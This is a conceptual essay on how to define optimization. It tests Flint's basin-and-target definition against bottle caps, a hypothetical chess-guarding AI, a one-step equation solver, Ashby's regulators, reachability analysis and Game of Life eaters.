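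Someone at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, objected that the first reason depends on an arbitrary choice of basin. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The molecules in the room bounce around until they hit the cap, and eventually all of them are in the bottle. This system fails Flint's test if the basin is defined, as he defined it, as the arrangements with all the water inside, but it passes if the basin includes every arrangement, even though the system behaves the same way in both cases.

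No passive material could work like this, because sorting molecules without using energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics. But a powered dehumidifier that drained into the bottle would do much the same thing, and that is enough for the argument.

The objection succeeds against Flint's wording, which lets the observer pick the set of starting states. It doesn't succeed against the mathematical definition, by which the basin contains *every* state that leads to the target. Three molecules are enough to show this:

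| Cap | Can molecules enter? | Can they leave? | Arrangements, out of eight, that end with all three inside for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | 0 |
| Ordinary | no | no | 1 |
| One-way | yes | no | 8 |

With the ordinary cap, the molecules all end up inside only if they all start inside, so the basin equals the target. With the one-way cap, the basin is eight times as large. She suggested nearly the same remedy herself, which is to always describe a basin larger than the target and let the system's behaviour determine whether it ends up in the target.

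The choice of state space is harder to settle. Another commenter pointed out that one can add variables to any description and have them return to zero at every step. For example, one could place a counter with 1,000 possible readings beside the ordinary capped bottle and have it reset every second. If the target is "water inside, counter at zero", the basin is 1,000 times as large as the target, even though the cap does nothing new. The commenter proposed using the simplest adequate description but doubted that this would make all observers agree.

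A slightly more detailed description has the same effect even without a counter. When someone shakes a capped bottle, the water sloshes and then settles. If the target is "water inside and still" and the basin is "water inside, still or moving", then by Flint's definition this is an optimizing system of the same kind as a ball in a valley. The cap keeps the water in the basin.

*Defining optimization*, an entry in Dovetail's research wiki, accepts that attractors are optimizers, though boring ones. Yet it lists the bottle cap as a difficult case because such a small addition so greatly reduces the number of states the system can reach later. The shaken bottle shows how little the bottle cap case differs from an attractor.

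### Guarding a chess position

In another comment under Flint's essay, Joe Collman challenged the size requirement from the opposite direction. He imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible. Once anything disturbs the position, the AI does not try to restore it. As with the cap, the target and the basin are the same set of states, here those in which the pieces are in place, because nothing puts a fallen piece back. Flint's definition therefore excludes both systems.

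But the AI might lock the door, brace the table against earthquakes and distract a child who reaches for the queen. It would be odd to deny that the AI optimizes just because it would not set a fallen queen upright. Collman thought the size requirement achieved little and needlessly ruled out goals of keeping things as they are.

One could count the guard as optimizing by describing more of the room. The target would be "pieces in place and no cat in the room", and the basin would be "pieces in place, with or without a cat". The guard removes the cat, so the system returns to its target after a perturbation. But describing more of the system also let us count the shaken bottle as optimizing, so it cannot explain why the guard seems to optimize and the cap does not.

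Collman preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, which gives every state or history a score. His criterion is that expected utility, the average score weighted by probability, should fall by less than some small amount δ under a given perturbation. Suppose the score is 1 if the pieces are still in place at midnight and 0 otherwise, and δ is 0.05. With invented numbers, letting a cat into the room has these effects:

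| System | Expected utility before | Expected utility after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess set with a guard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Chess set without a guard | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Chess set already knocked over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the guarded set meets the criterion. The criterion also avoids the problem with the Go master. Removing the guard would improve the position's chances if a better one were waiting in the next room, but Collman compares the guarded set with and without the cat, not with and without the guard.

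In the third row, pieces that are already on the floor also pass, because they have no utility to lose. Requiring utility to be high at the start would easily fix this, but it wouldn't exclude the bottle cap. If the score is 1 when the water is still in the bottle at midnight, and the perturbation is a knock that tips the bottle over, a tight cap keeps the expected utility close to 1. A rock passes in the same way if the score is 1 when it remains in one piece and the perturbation is a kick. Collman's criterion therefore includes the guard, but it also includes the things that the size requirement was meant to exclude.

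The cap and the guard differ in how many perturbations they can withstand. A cap fails as soon as someone unscrews it. A commenter under Filan's post imagined a superintelligent cap with arms and a factory, which people could not get off the bottle no matter how hard they tried. On this view, a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of circumstances, including hostile ones. Another commenter asked how to count or weight the circumstances, since boulders do better than people at some tasks under realistic conditions. Staying in one place through a storm is presumably such a task. Counting perturbations measures how secure something is, and even a boulder can score highly on that measure.

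*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note, treats staying in place as the basic idea and as a starting point for a definition of optimization. The system starts in any state that some set of constraints allows and runs for t steps. The constraints are t-robust if every state it could then be in belongs to the target region. For the bottle, "the cap is on" is such a constraint for as long as the cap holds. Taken literally, the formula checks only the state after t steps, so a system that left the target region and came back in time would also pass, although the note describes the condition as keeping the system inside.

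The note rejects Flint's definition as far too lenient because it includes a ball that rolls downhill. Its own basic notion includes a bottle cap, which Flint excludes. It does not call the cap an optimizer, and it prefers the word "constraint" partly because a constraint need not have a purpose. The step from constraint to optimization, which would have to distinguish the cap from the guard, remains unwritten.

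### The tortoise and the fencer

Long before this debate, W. Ross Ashby treated shells and skilled defenders together in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as keeping certain essential variables, such as an animal's temperature or blood volume, within the limits that allow it to live. A regulator is whatever stops outside disturbances from pushing these variables out of range. The animal is alive at the start, so every case of successful regulation begins in the target set, and ideally the animal never leaves it.

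A tortoise's shell is a passive regulator, which reduces bites and blows to negligible disturbances of the tissue inside. Tree bark and the human skull are others, and a bottle cap could be added to the list. A fencer without armour is at the other extreme, watching the opponent and parrying each thrust. Ashby considered these two ways of blocking disturbances "fundamentally the same". In both, the essential variables end up almost as they would have been without the attack. He gives the example of someone choosing between two heated water baths after testing each for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects it was exposed to.

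Ashby also described regulation as a game, which shows how the two extremes differ. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is *a*. One of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four replies, of which two are enough to show the point:

| Disturbance | Outcome of reply β | Outcome of reply γ |
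|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a |
| 2 | d | a |
| 3 | a | a |
| 4 | b | a |
| 5 | a | b |

A regulator that always replies γ beats the first four disturbances without checking which one it faces, and loses only to the fifth. A bottle cap is this kind of regulator. It does the same thing whether someone tips the bottle, shakes it or leaves it in the sun, and someone unscrewing it corresponds to row 5. A regulator that checks which disturbance it faces can always win by replying γ to the first four and β to the fifth. The chess guard has to work this way, because different threats need different replies, such as removing a cat or bracing a table.

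The fixed reply works only because *a* appears four times in column γ. Suppose there are r possible disturbances and c replies, and that no outcome appears more than k times in any column. A single outcome can then cover at most k × c of the rows, so the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below

r / (k × c).

In this table r is 5 and k is 4. With one reply, the minimum is 5/4, so there must be at least two outcomes, and always replying γ gives exactly two. With two replies, the minimum is 5/8, which allows a single outcome. If no outcome appears twice in a column, k is 1, and only more replies can lower the minimum. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, and because it is a fact about tables, no invention could get around it.

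The formula has separate terms for passive and active defence but none for the size of the basin. A thicker shell or a tighter cap makes more disturbances lead to the same outcome, which raises k. An alert guard with several possible replies raises c.

### Returning and staying

Ashby used "disturbance" in two senses, and the dispute over the size requirement largely turns on the difference. In his chapter on stability, a disturbance has already moved the system out of its resting state, and the question is whether it comes back. In symbols, if T is the rule that takes each state to the next, and D moves the system from its resting state *a* to the state D(a), then *a* is stable under D if the sequence

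D(a), T(D(a)), T(T(D(a))), …

leads back to *a*. A cube tilted by 5 degrees falls back onto its face, a cone balanced on its point falls over, and a billiard ball stays wherever one pushes it. The answer can depend on D, since a pencil standing on its flat end may survive a tilt of 1 degree but not one of 5.

In the chapters on regulation, a disturbance is only a threat, and a good regulator prevents it from having any effect on the variables that matter. A mouse that runs into its hole when the cat approaches has, as Ashby puts it, reacted to the threat instead of the disaster. Flint's size requirement concerns return after a displacement. Collman's guard has to stop threats. A system can do either without the other:

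| System and target | Returns after leaving the target? | Stops threats before they reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley, at the bottom | yes | no |
| Ordinary cap, water inside | no | yes, always in the same way |
| One-way cap, water inside | yes | yes, always in the same way |
| Chess guard, pieces in place | no | yes, in different ways |
| Billiard ball, where it lies | no | no |

The answers depend partly on how wide the target is. Ashby's water bath, for example, has to stay between 36 and 37 °C. Its thermostat reacts to a cold flask only once the water begins to cool. If it switches the heater on at 36.4 °C, the bath may never leave the permitted range. But if the target is exactly 36.5 °C, the bath keeps leaving it and coming back.

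Such a regulator can never be perfect, because it detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. If it held the temperature exactly constant, it would have no information about what to correct. Ashby's solution is to tolerate small errors and use them to prevent large ones. A chess guard could do the same if a pawn that has slid by a millimetre still counts as in place. If any movement ends the game, the guard cannot use small errors this way and has to detect threats before they reach the board, for example with a camera on the door. Collman's guard therefore needs foresight that a thermostat lacks, but the size requirement excludes it because, unlike a thermostat, it cannot correct errors after they occur.

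This suggests dropping the requirement and asking whether a system uses information about its surroundings to choose among several responses. A commenter on Filan's post proposed nearly the same test, in which an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and use what it senses to guide what it does so that some objective tends to increase. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and has only one response. The liver responds to the state of the blood but not to a bank balance, which fits Filan's own verdict. But the ball in the valley also fails, so Flint would have to give up one of his main examples to adopt this test. Ashby would not have used it to define regulation either, since it leaves out the tortoise's shell.

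The test also has to specify a time, because the result can change. A capable guard might decide that the safest course is to encase the board in resin and then switch itself off. The pieces would be safer than before, but the resin block would sense nothing and would respond to every disturbance in the same way. Like the bottle cap, it would be a rigid object made by an optimizer.

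## A solver that answers in one step: starting outside the target

The bottle cap and the chess guard both start in their target states. In a comment under *The ground of optimization*, John Wentworth described a program that starts with no answer. It differentiates a convex function and uses algebra to find the point where the slope is zero. Because it never has a guess to improve, it is hard to say where it would start moving towards its target. Wentworth considered it a clear case of optimization, and his main complaint about Flint's definition was that it excluded optimizers that don't iterate.

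### Solving for zero slope

Suppose the input is

3x² − 12x + 7.

The slope of 3x² is 6x, the slope of −12x is −12, and the slope of the constant 7 is 0, so the slope of the whole function is 6x − 12. The solver sets this to zero, divides 12 by 6 and outputs x = 2. The slope rises steadily from left to right, so the function is convex and 2 is its global minimum. Rewriting the function as 3(x − 2)² − 5 confirms this, because a square is never negative. The solver does not need this check, and it never computes the value of the function at 2 or anywhere else.

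Gradient descent, the method of the square-root program, can minimize the same function. With a step size of 0.05, a first estimate of 5 becomes 4.1, then 3.47, then 3.03, and each step leaves 70% of the error. With a step size of 1/6, however, the first step goes straight to the answer:

x − (6x − 12)/6 = x − x + 2 = 2.

The old estimate cancels out. If a program with the smaller step size is an optimizing system, this one should be too, since it recovers from any change to its estimate in a single step. Yet a compiler could simplify the line to "write 2", so there is no sharp boundary between improving an estimate and replacing it.

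### Does every program optimize?

Flint replied that most solvers used in practice iterate internally. Even for division, a processor may work out the answer a few digits at a time. But he conceded that some methods with several steps fall outside his definition. His example was Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, which does not recover if a bit flips while it is running.

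A function of two variables shows why. To minimize x² + xy + y² − 4x − 5y, a solver sets both slopes to zero:

2x + y = 4
x + 2y = 5.

Gaussian elimination subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which leaves 1.5y = 3. So y is 2, and the first equation then gives x = 1. Now suppose a flipped bit changes the stored 3 (binary 11) to 1 (binary 01). The program then solves 1.5y = 1 and outputs y = 2/3 and x = 5/3. No later step returns to the original equations, so nothing corrects the error.

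Flint acknowledged that his use of the term departs from common usage. His essay begins with the common usage, in which an optimization algorithm is a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to an optimization problem. Wentworth's solver fits that description.

Another commenter, Newstorkcity, thought the solver did satisfy Flint's definition. A computer stores the answer in a register, a place in the processor that holds one number. The register may contain anything before the solver runs and contains the solution afterwards, so Newstorkcity took all its possible contents as the basin and the solution as the target. The system would stop optimizing once it had its answer, but a programmer could put the solver in a loop that kept reading a function from an input register and updating the output. The basin would then include every combination of input and output.

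Wentworth saw no reason for the target to be smaller than the basin, and no obvious way to perturb the system and still get the right result. He also denied that the target was a subset of the basin, because the system moved from one set of states to a different set. Newstorkcity replied that with a single built-in function, the right answer is one number among all those the register could hold, so the target is both a subset of the basin and smaller than it.

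Wentworth answered that this argument would apply to every deterministic program with an output. A payroll program, for example, also starts with arbitrary data in a register and finishes with a definite number. Newstorkcity accepted that nearly every program optimizes under the definition, and that a program that writes its answer immediately is, if anything, more optimized than one that approaches it gradually. Wentworth insisted that the solver is an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition should explain that sense.

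Flint could hardly have agreed with Newstorkcity either, because one of his examples of an AI system that does *not* optimize is a neural network that identifies faces. For any given photograph, that network's output register can also hold anything at the start and ends up holding one answer.

Wentworth made the same objection to Adam Shimi in the comments under *Selection vs Control*. Shimi suggested taking the initial state of the whole computer as the starting point, since running the program is still a trajectory through the computer's states. Wentworth replied that the initial states might not overlap with the target at all. In that case neither set would contain the other, so the target would be neither larger nor smaller than the set of initial states in that sense.

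Shimi was more troubled by the word "smaller", and wondered whether a system is still optimizing if the target contains all possible states but one. Shimi considered comparing the sizes of the two sets as a ratio. For a register with 32 possible values and 31 acceptable ones, Yudkowsky's formula would give log₂(32/31), or about 0.05 bits. Using a ratio makes optimization a matter of degree, and it also works for sets that do not overlap, because one can count the states in each.

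Wentworth's other examples are heaps, parallel testing and markets, which seem to have even less to do with a path from start to finish. A heap stores items in layers so that none ranks above the one it hangs from, so the best item is always at the top. In parallel testing, someone tries all the options at once and keeps the best, so there is no first guess to improve on. Wentworth compared markets to the solver. Suppose that at a price of p euros, customers want 120 − 10p loaves and bakers offer 20p. The two quantities match at 4 euros and 80 loaves, and one can find this price by solving an equation, much as the solver does.

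All three still take time to produce their results. Someone has to build the heap and run the tests, and buyers and sellers may have to try several prices before they settle on 4 euros. So Shimi is right that each has an initial state, but they may lack an initial *answer* to compare with the final one.

David Manheim, who earlier illustrated selection with a rocket designer under the name Davidmanheim, calls this method a "direct solution". The solver fits Demski's distinction awkwardly because it would count as a controller although it steers nothing. Unlike simulated annealing, it tests no options, and Demski counted an optimizer that can test nothing as a controller, treating the function's source code as the equivalent of a missile's sensors. The commenter with the hot tub compared search to estimating an area with many thin trapezoids and control to working out the integral exactly,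 which would also make the solver a controller.

The solver also doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it does not search, although it represents its objective explicitly as the coefficients 3, −12 and 7. Of the definitions so far, only the textbook definition of an optimization problem, which mentions neither time nor a starting state, easily covers it.

### A counter and a register

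A model of a very small computer is enough to settle whether the solver starts outside its target. The model and the comparisons based on it are original to this report.

The computer has one output register, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 31, and a program counter, which records the next instruction. The counter is 0 before the solver runs and 1 afterwards. A state is a pair (counter, register), so there are 64 states. The solver minimizes 3x² − 12x + 7. It moves from any state (0, r) to (1, 2), and it stays in any state (1, r) because it has finished.

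The starting set is the 32 states with the counter at 0. If success means having finished with the right answer, the target is the single state (1, 2). The two sets are disjoint because the counter differs. Even (0, 2), in which the register already contains the right number, is not in the target.

Without the counter, a state is just the content of the register, so the starting set is every number from 0 to 31, which includes the target, 2. Keeping the counter but treating any state with 2 in the register as a success also makes the starting set and the target overlap.

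| Program | State includes | Success means | States in the starting set | States in the target | States in both | States in the basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs once | counter and register | finished, with 2 in the register | 32 | 1 | 0 | 33 of 64 |
| Runs once | counter and register | 2 in the register | 32 | 2 | 1 | 33 of 64 |
| Runs once | register only | 2 in the register | 32 | 1 | 1 | 32 of 32 |
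| Loops | counter and register | 2 in the register | 32 | 2 | 1 | 64 of 64 |

Wentworth and Newstorkcity described the same machine, one as a whole computer and the other as a single register. Whether the start and the target overlap depends on which description is used.

But the two descriptions are not equally good. In the 31 states outside the basin in the first two rows, the program has finished and the register contains a wrong number. If someone changes the 2 to a 5 after the program has stopped, the 5 remains, but if they write the 5 before the program runs, the solver replaces it. The register contains 5 in both cases, so its content alone does not determine what happens next. The description in the third row is reliable only as long as nobody changes the register after the program stops. The looping program does not need this condition, because it corrects a wrong number whenever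 one appears.

Flint's square-root program also stops, and if someone alters the estimate after that, nothing corrects it. In a full description of the computer, "finished with √2" is outside the starting set, just as (1, 2) is here. Flint avoids the problem by describing the states only by the current estimate. If he may leave out the program counter, a defender of the solver may too. But gradient descent can correct changes made during its many steps, whereas the solver tolerates a change only before its one write.

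A full description can also remove the shrinkage that Newstorkcity relied on. The solver turns 32 possible states into one by discarding the register's old content. A reversible machine would have to keep that content somewhere, so the 32 starting states would lead to 32 different final states.

### Arriving and staying

The discussion treated the basin and the set of allowed starting states as the same thing. Wentworth asked Newstorkcity to specify the basin, which Wentworth described as the allowed initial conditions, and added that the target had to be a subset of them. Flint's definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin, but the basin need not be the set of states from which anyone starts the process. In the first row of the table, the target lies inside the basin but outside the starting set, so Wentworth's claim is true of the basin and Newstorkcity's is true of the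 starting set.

Whether a target always belongs to its own basin depends on what it means to end up there. Let F be the rule that takes each state to the next, and Fⁿ(x) the state after n steps from x. If arriving is enough, a state x belongs to the basin of a target T when

Fⁿ(x) is in T for some n ≥ 0.

Every state in T satisfies this at n = 0, so the target always lies in its own basin. If the system must also stay in the target, as in the usual definition of a basin, the target is certain to lie in its basin only if the system never leaves it. The ball in the ten-position valley passes through position 2 on its way from 1 to 4. With position 2 as the target, the basin is positions 1 and 2 if the ball only has to arrive, but it is empty if the ball has to stay.

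Neither condition involves the starting set, so it can lie entirely inside the basin and entirely outside the target, like the fenced-off positions 1, 2 and 3 when the target is position 4. In an example from Flint's essay, people in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint build a house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. Flint's basin is every arrangement of materials and people who are still able to work, including the finished house. But the natural starting set is an empty site with a pile of materials, which doesn't overlap with the target.

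Mathematicians have separate names for reaching a set and staying in it. In the 1999 lecture notes *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin asks two questions about a set that a system does not automatically stay in: how a system that starts inside can remain there for as long as possible, and how one that starts outside can get in as soon as possible. The first question applies to the chess guard and the second to the missile.

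The *capture basin* of a set C contains every state from which the system can reach C in finite time. The *viability kernel* of C contains the states in C from which the system can remain in C forever. The kernel therefore lies inside C, and C lies inside the capture basin. Aubin also defines both with a time limit. When the limit is zero, both equal C. Raising the limit never shrinks the capture basin or enlarges the kernel.

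Aubin's definitions are for systems that change continuously, but they work just as well for the ball. Let C consist of position 4, where the ball rests, and position 9, which it only passes through on its way to 10:

| Time limit | Positions from which the ball reaches 4 or 9 in time | Positions from which it is at 4 or 9 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ticks | 4, 9 | 4, 9 |
| 1 tick | 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 4 |
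| 2 ticks | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4 |
| 3 ticks or more | 1 to 9 | 4 |

The ball ends up in C for good only from positions 1 to 7. These are the positions from which it reaches the viability kernel, position 4. So for a system that follows a fixed rule in separate steps, the basin of attraction is the capture basin of the viability kernel. Flint's definition combines the two ideas in the phrase "tends to evolve towards".

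*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) relates the same two sets when there are also limits on where the system may go. If the target lies within those limits and the system can stay in it forever, then the system can remain within the limits forever from any state in the capture basin, because it can reach the target without leaving them and then stay there. If it can't stay in the target, reaching it doesn't guarantee that the system can remain within the limits afterwards.

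### How control theory states the problem

Engineers who need to know whether a system will reach a target specify the starting set and the target separately. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) does this for systems that a neural network controls. It begins with a set of initial states and computes a sequence of sets R₀, R₁, …, R_N, where Rₜ contains every state the system could be in after t steps. The system passes if

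R_N lies inside the goal set, and no Rₜ touches the states to avoid at step t.

For the one-step solver, R₀ is the 32 states in which it has not yet run, and R₁ is the single state (1, 2), so the solver meets the condition. The condition does not compare R₀ with the goal.

The sets for a neural network are usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the method uses larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger sets pass the check, the real system must pass too. A failure is inconclusive, because the larger sets may fail even when the exact ones would pass.

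One can also work backward from the target to find every state that leads to it, then check whether the starting set lies within that result. Forward calculation begins with the starting set and checks whether the results lie in the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both directions. It notes that no existing algorithm computes the backward sets directly at a large scale, and proposes ways to approximate them. The backward calculation makes it particularly clear that the target, the set computed from it, and the starting set are three different sets.

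The backward set also depends on timing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a backward reachable *set*, the states from which a system can be in the target at exactly the end of a given period, from a backward reachable *tube*, the states from which it can be in the target at any moment during the period. If the ball's target is position 9 and the period is one tick, the set is position 8 alone, because a ball that starts at 9 will have left by the end of the tick. The tube is positions 8 and 9. Under the exact-time condition, then, the states that lead to a target need not include the target itself. Not all papers use these terms the same way. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) uses "set" for what it acknowledges most others call a tube.

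That paper replaces regions of attraction with reach-avoid sets, the states from which some choice of controls brings the system to its target without entering an unsafe region. The change matters if a system has controls, because a region of attraction depends on one fixed rule for using them. For example, under the rule "leave the brake on", a car parked outside a garage is not in the garage's region of attraction, but it is in the reach-avoid set if a driver could get it there safely.

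Flint's vague phrases about tendencies and perturbations also have precise counterparts. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026), a starting state qualifies if the system can reach the target before the unsafe set, within a time limit, with a probability greater than a threshold p. This threshold, which somebody has to choose, is the counterpart of "tends to". If a missile fired from a certain distance has a 90% chance of hitting, that distance qualifies for p = 0.8 but not for p = 0.95.

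Bansal and colleagues treat perturbations as a game between one player who controls the system and another who controls the disturbance within fixed limits. If the target is desirable, a state counts only if the controller can reach the target despite the worst disturbance within those limits. To be safe, the calculation gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it respond instantly to whatever the controller does. This covers perturbations that never stop, which Flint's definition leaves open. For the solver, all 32 starting states count if people may overwrite the register only before it runs, but none counts if they may also do so afterwards.

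The "target" in these calculations can be a set of states to avoid. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, it is the set of states in which two aircraft are less than five miles apart horizontally, closer than aviation rules allow. The backward set then contains the states from which even the best steering may not keep the aircraft far enough apart, so pilots should stay out of it.

In *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, Aubin and Lesne study functions that give each state a height, such as the energy of a molecule or the cost function of an optimization problem. They reverse the usual roles of start and target by starting inside a well and taking its rim as the target, whereas someone minimizing the function would target the bottom. They ask from which states a path of limited speed can reach the rim at a given time without going above it first. The resulting times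 measure how long it takes to escape from a local minimum, where simulated annealing can get stuck.

Reachability theory gives a good reason to drop the requirement that the starting states include the target, but it does not define optimization. It covers only whether a system gets from one set of states to another, and a stone that falls off a cliff does that without optimizing anything.

### A program that prints 17

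Suppose a second program ignores its input and writes 17 in the register. Its starting set is the same 32 states, its target is (1, 17), and its basin has 33 states. Every number in the table above is the same for both programs. Leaving out the counter makes the target a subset of the starting set for both, and putting either program in a loop extends its basin to all 64 states. Restoring the overlap therefore does not answer Wentworth's objection that every program would qualify.

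Yudkowsky's measure doesn't separate the two programs either if an observer may choose the ranking. The solver's output is the best of 32 numbers when lower values of 3x² − 12x + 7 are better, which scores 5 bits, and the other program, which prints 17, also scores 5 bits when lower values of (x − 17)² are better. If the observer has to use the first function for both, 18 of the 32 numbers are at least as good as 17, so printing 17 scores only 0.8 bits. But a program that simply prints 2 would then score 5 bits, the same as the solver, so even with a single function, the output doesn't show whether a program solved the problem or just happened to print the solution.

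The difference appears when the function changes:

| Input function | Lowest at | Solver's output | Output of the program that prints 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x² − 12x + 7 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 2x² − 20x + 1 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| x² − 34x + 300 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The solver's answer depends on the objective, while the program that prints 17 is right only when the minimum is at 17. If the input is (x − m)², where m is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 31, the solver scores 5 bits every time and the other program averages about 1.5.

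Adding the input to the description of the state is not enough by itself. The target of Newstorkcity's looping solver is every pair of a function and its minimum, while the other program's target is every pair of a function and the number 17. With the same 32 possible functions, each target has 32 pairs out of 1,024. When someone changes the function, the solver's old answer becomes wrong, so the solver is outside its target until the next pass through the loop brings it back. The other program never leaves its target, and in that respect it resembles the bottle cap.

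Flint's idea of retargetability comes close to this, but small changes can redirect both programs. A programmer can make the second one print 18 by editing one number. What matters is that the solver's input is itself the standard for judging its output. The test is therefore whether

output(f) minimizes f, for every function f in some varied class.

This gives a clear sense in which the solver is a stronger optimizer than a random program, as Wentworth wanted. It requires no estimate, repeated steps or overlap between start and target. It also resembles Vanessa Kosoy's requirement that an agent be able to steer many different worlds, although the solver doesn't have to learn which problem it faces.

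The test still depends on how one reads the input. Consider a program that receives the three numbers 3, −12 and 7 and outputs the first. Its answer is wrong if the numbers stand for 3x² − 12x + 7, but right if they are a code for (x − 3)², with the other two numbers as padding. Under the second reading, the program is right for every other input too. An ordinary program has documentation that defines what the numbers mean. Nothing comparable exists for a tree, which has no input register where someone could enter a different objective. The test can show that a solver does more than print a number, but it cannot determine whether a tree optimizes.

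## An eater in Conway's Game of Life

A tree has no input register, but you can change its surroundings and see what happens. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021) turned this kind of test into exact definitions. They based the definitions on Flint's optimizing systems and applied them to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970.

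Life takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each tick, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. There are no players and no chance events, so the first board determines all the later ones.

A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears in the same shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a pattern that stays the same when left alone and can destroy certain other patterns without suffering permanent damage. According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, the smallest one that destroys gliders has seven live cells and recovers in four ticks. Here a glider approaches it from the upper left (O is live, a dot is dead):

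```
tick 0      tick 1      tick 2      tick 3      tick 4
..O.....    .O......    ..O.....    ........    ........
O.O.....    ..OO....    ...O....    ..O.....    ........
.OO.....    .OOO....    .O......    ........    ........
....OO..    ...OOO..    .....O..    ....OO..    ....OO..
....O.O.    ....O.O.    ...OO.O.    ....O.O.    ....O.O.
......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.
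......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO
```

At tick 2 the eater has lost its upper left corner. But the dead corner then has exactly three live neighbours, so it comes back at tick 3. The last remnant of the glider has no live neighbours and dies.

### Placing a pattern in a context

Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley, because it ends up in the same state from a variety of starting positions. They compare a glider to a satellite, since a collision can redirect it and nothing brings it back to its old course.

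In their definitions, a *pattern* is a complete board, which assigns live or dead to every cell. The object under study is a pattern p with finitely many live cells. Its surroundings are another pattern, the *context* c. Since both cover the whole grid, a third pattern, the *mask* m, marks the cells that come from p. Combining the three is called *instantiation*:

cₘ(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m marks the cell (i, j), and c(i, j) if it does not.

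By default, the mask marks the live cells of p and all their neighbours. For the eater, it marks 28 cells, 7 live and 21 dead. Instantiation overwrites any live cells the context has there.

A *property* P is a set of boards, and it plays the role of the target set. A run *achieves* P if at least one of its boards, including the first, belongs to P. The main definition is then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from cₘ(p) achieves P.

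The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. There is always exactly one such set, because each context passes or fails independently of the others.

Krakovna and Kumar call p the agent and c the environment, which brings back a division Flint had avoided. The rules of Life don't favour any particular boundary between the two, and both are made of the same kind of cell, so whoever chooses the mask decides where the boundary is.

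### Ten gliders and an empty context

Let P contain a single board, the one with the eater alone. The table shows what happens in several contexts:

| Context | First board in the target? | Ticks until the eater is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Glider in the position shown at tick 0 | no | 4 |
| The same glider k cells further back along its diagonal | no | 4 + 4k |
| No live cells | yes | 0 |
| Glider moving away from the eater | no | never |

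Suppose C consists of the glider at tick 0 and the nine gliders from 1 to 9 cells further back. None of these ten starting boards is in the target, but every run reaches it, so the eater is robust for P within C. If we add the empty context, exactly one starting board is in the target. The eater is still robust, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the starting boards overlap the target. The definition therefore answers Wentworth's objection that some optimizers start nowhere near their target.

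The basin includes all eleven contexts. Unlike the basins in earlier examples, it is a set of surroundings instead of complete states. Sometimes none of the starting boards it produces is in the target. For example, let p be a single live cell and let P contain only the empty board. With nothing around it, the cell dies at the first tick, so the empty context is in the basin. But every starting board contains that live cell, so none is empty.

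Listing a whole basin is difficult. The eater's basin includes far more than approaching gliders, because many other patterns die out before they reach the eater. It also excludes some approaching gliders. Life Lexicon, a glossary of Life terms, describes a larger eater that can destroy a glider in a position where the glider would destroy the seven-cell eater. The larger eater can destroy gliders on four adjacent diagonals but takes longer to recover from each, so a second glider might arrive too soon.

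### Achieving a property and fixing it

All ten glider runs pass through each of the five boards pictured above. For instance, the glider that starts nine cells further back reaches the tick-0 position after 36 ticks. The eater is therefore also robust for the property "glider in the position shown at tick 0". This target meets the definition as well as "eater alone" does, and it is just as small.

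A stricter condition separates them. A run *fixes* a property P if it is in P from some tick onward, and all ten runs fix only one of the five boards, the eater alone. Krakovna and Kumar considered requiring this, but kept the weaker condition because the two are equivalent for stable properties. A property P is stable if every board in P leads to a board in P, so a run that reaches P can't leave it.

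Any property becomes stable once it includes every board that its members evolve into. For example, a blinker is a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. The property "horizontal blinker alone" is unstable because every run that reaches it leaves it at the next tick. Adding "vertical blinker alone" makes it stable.

However, the larger property can be easier to achieve. If P contains only a board with a single live cell, stabilizing P adds the empty board. Two adjacent live cells on an otherwise dead board have one live neighbour each, so both die in the next step. That run achieves the enlarged property without ever having exactly one live cell.

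The difference matters most for systems that start in their target. A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, never changes when left alone. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to the bottle cap. Take as the property "a block in this place", whatever else is on the board. Every run that starts with the block achieves this at tick 0, so the block is robust within every possible context, even one that destroys it. A single live cell on the same row, with one dead cell between it and the block, is enough to do this:

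```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2
......     ......     ..O...
.OO.O.     .OOO..     .O.O..
.OO...     .OOO..     .O.O..
......     ......     ..O...
```

The six cells at tick 2 are a beehive, another stable pattern. We have to keep the original property and require the run to fix it, which this run does not do. Making the property stable would not help, because that would add the beehive to the target.

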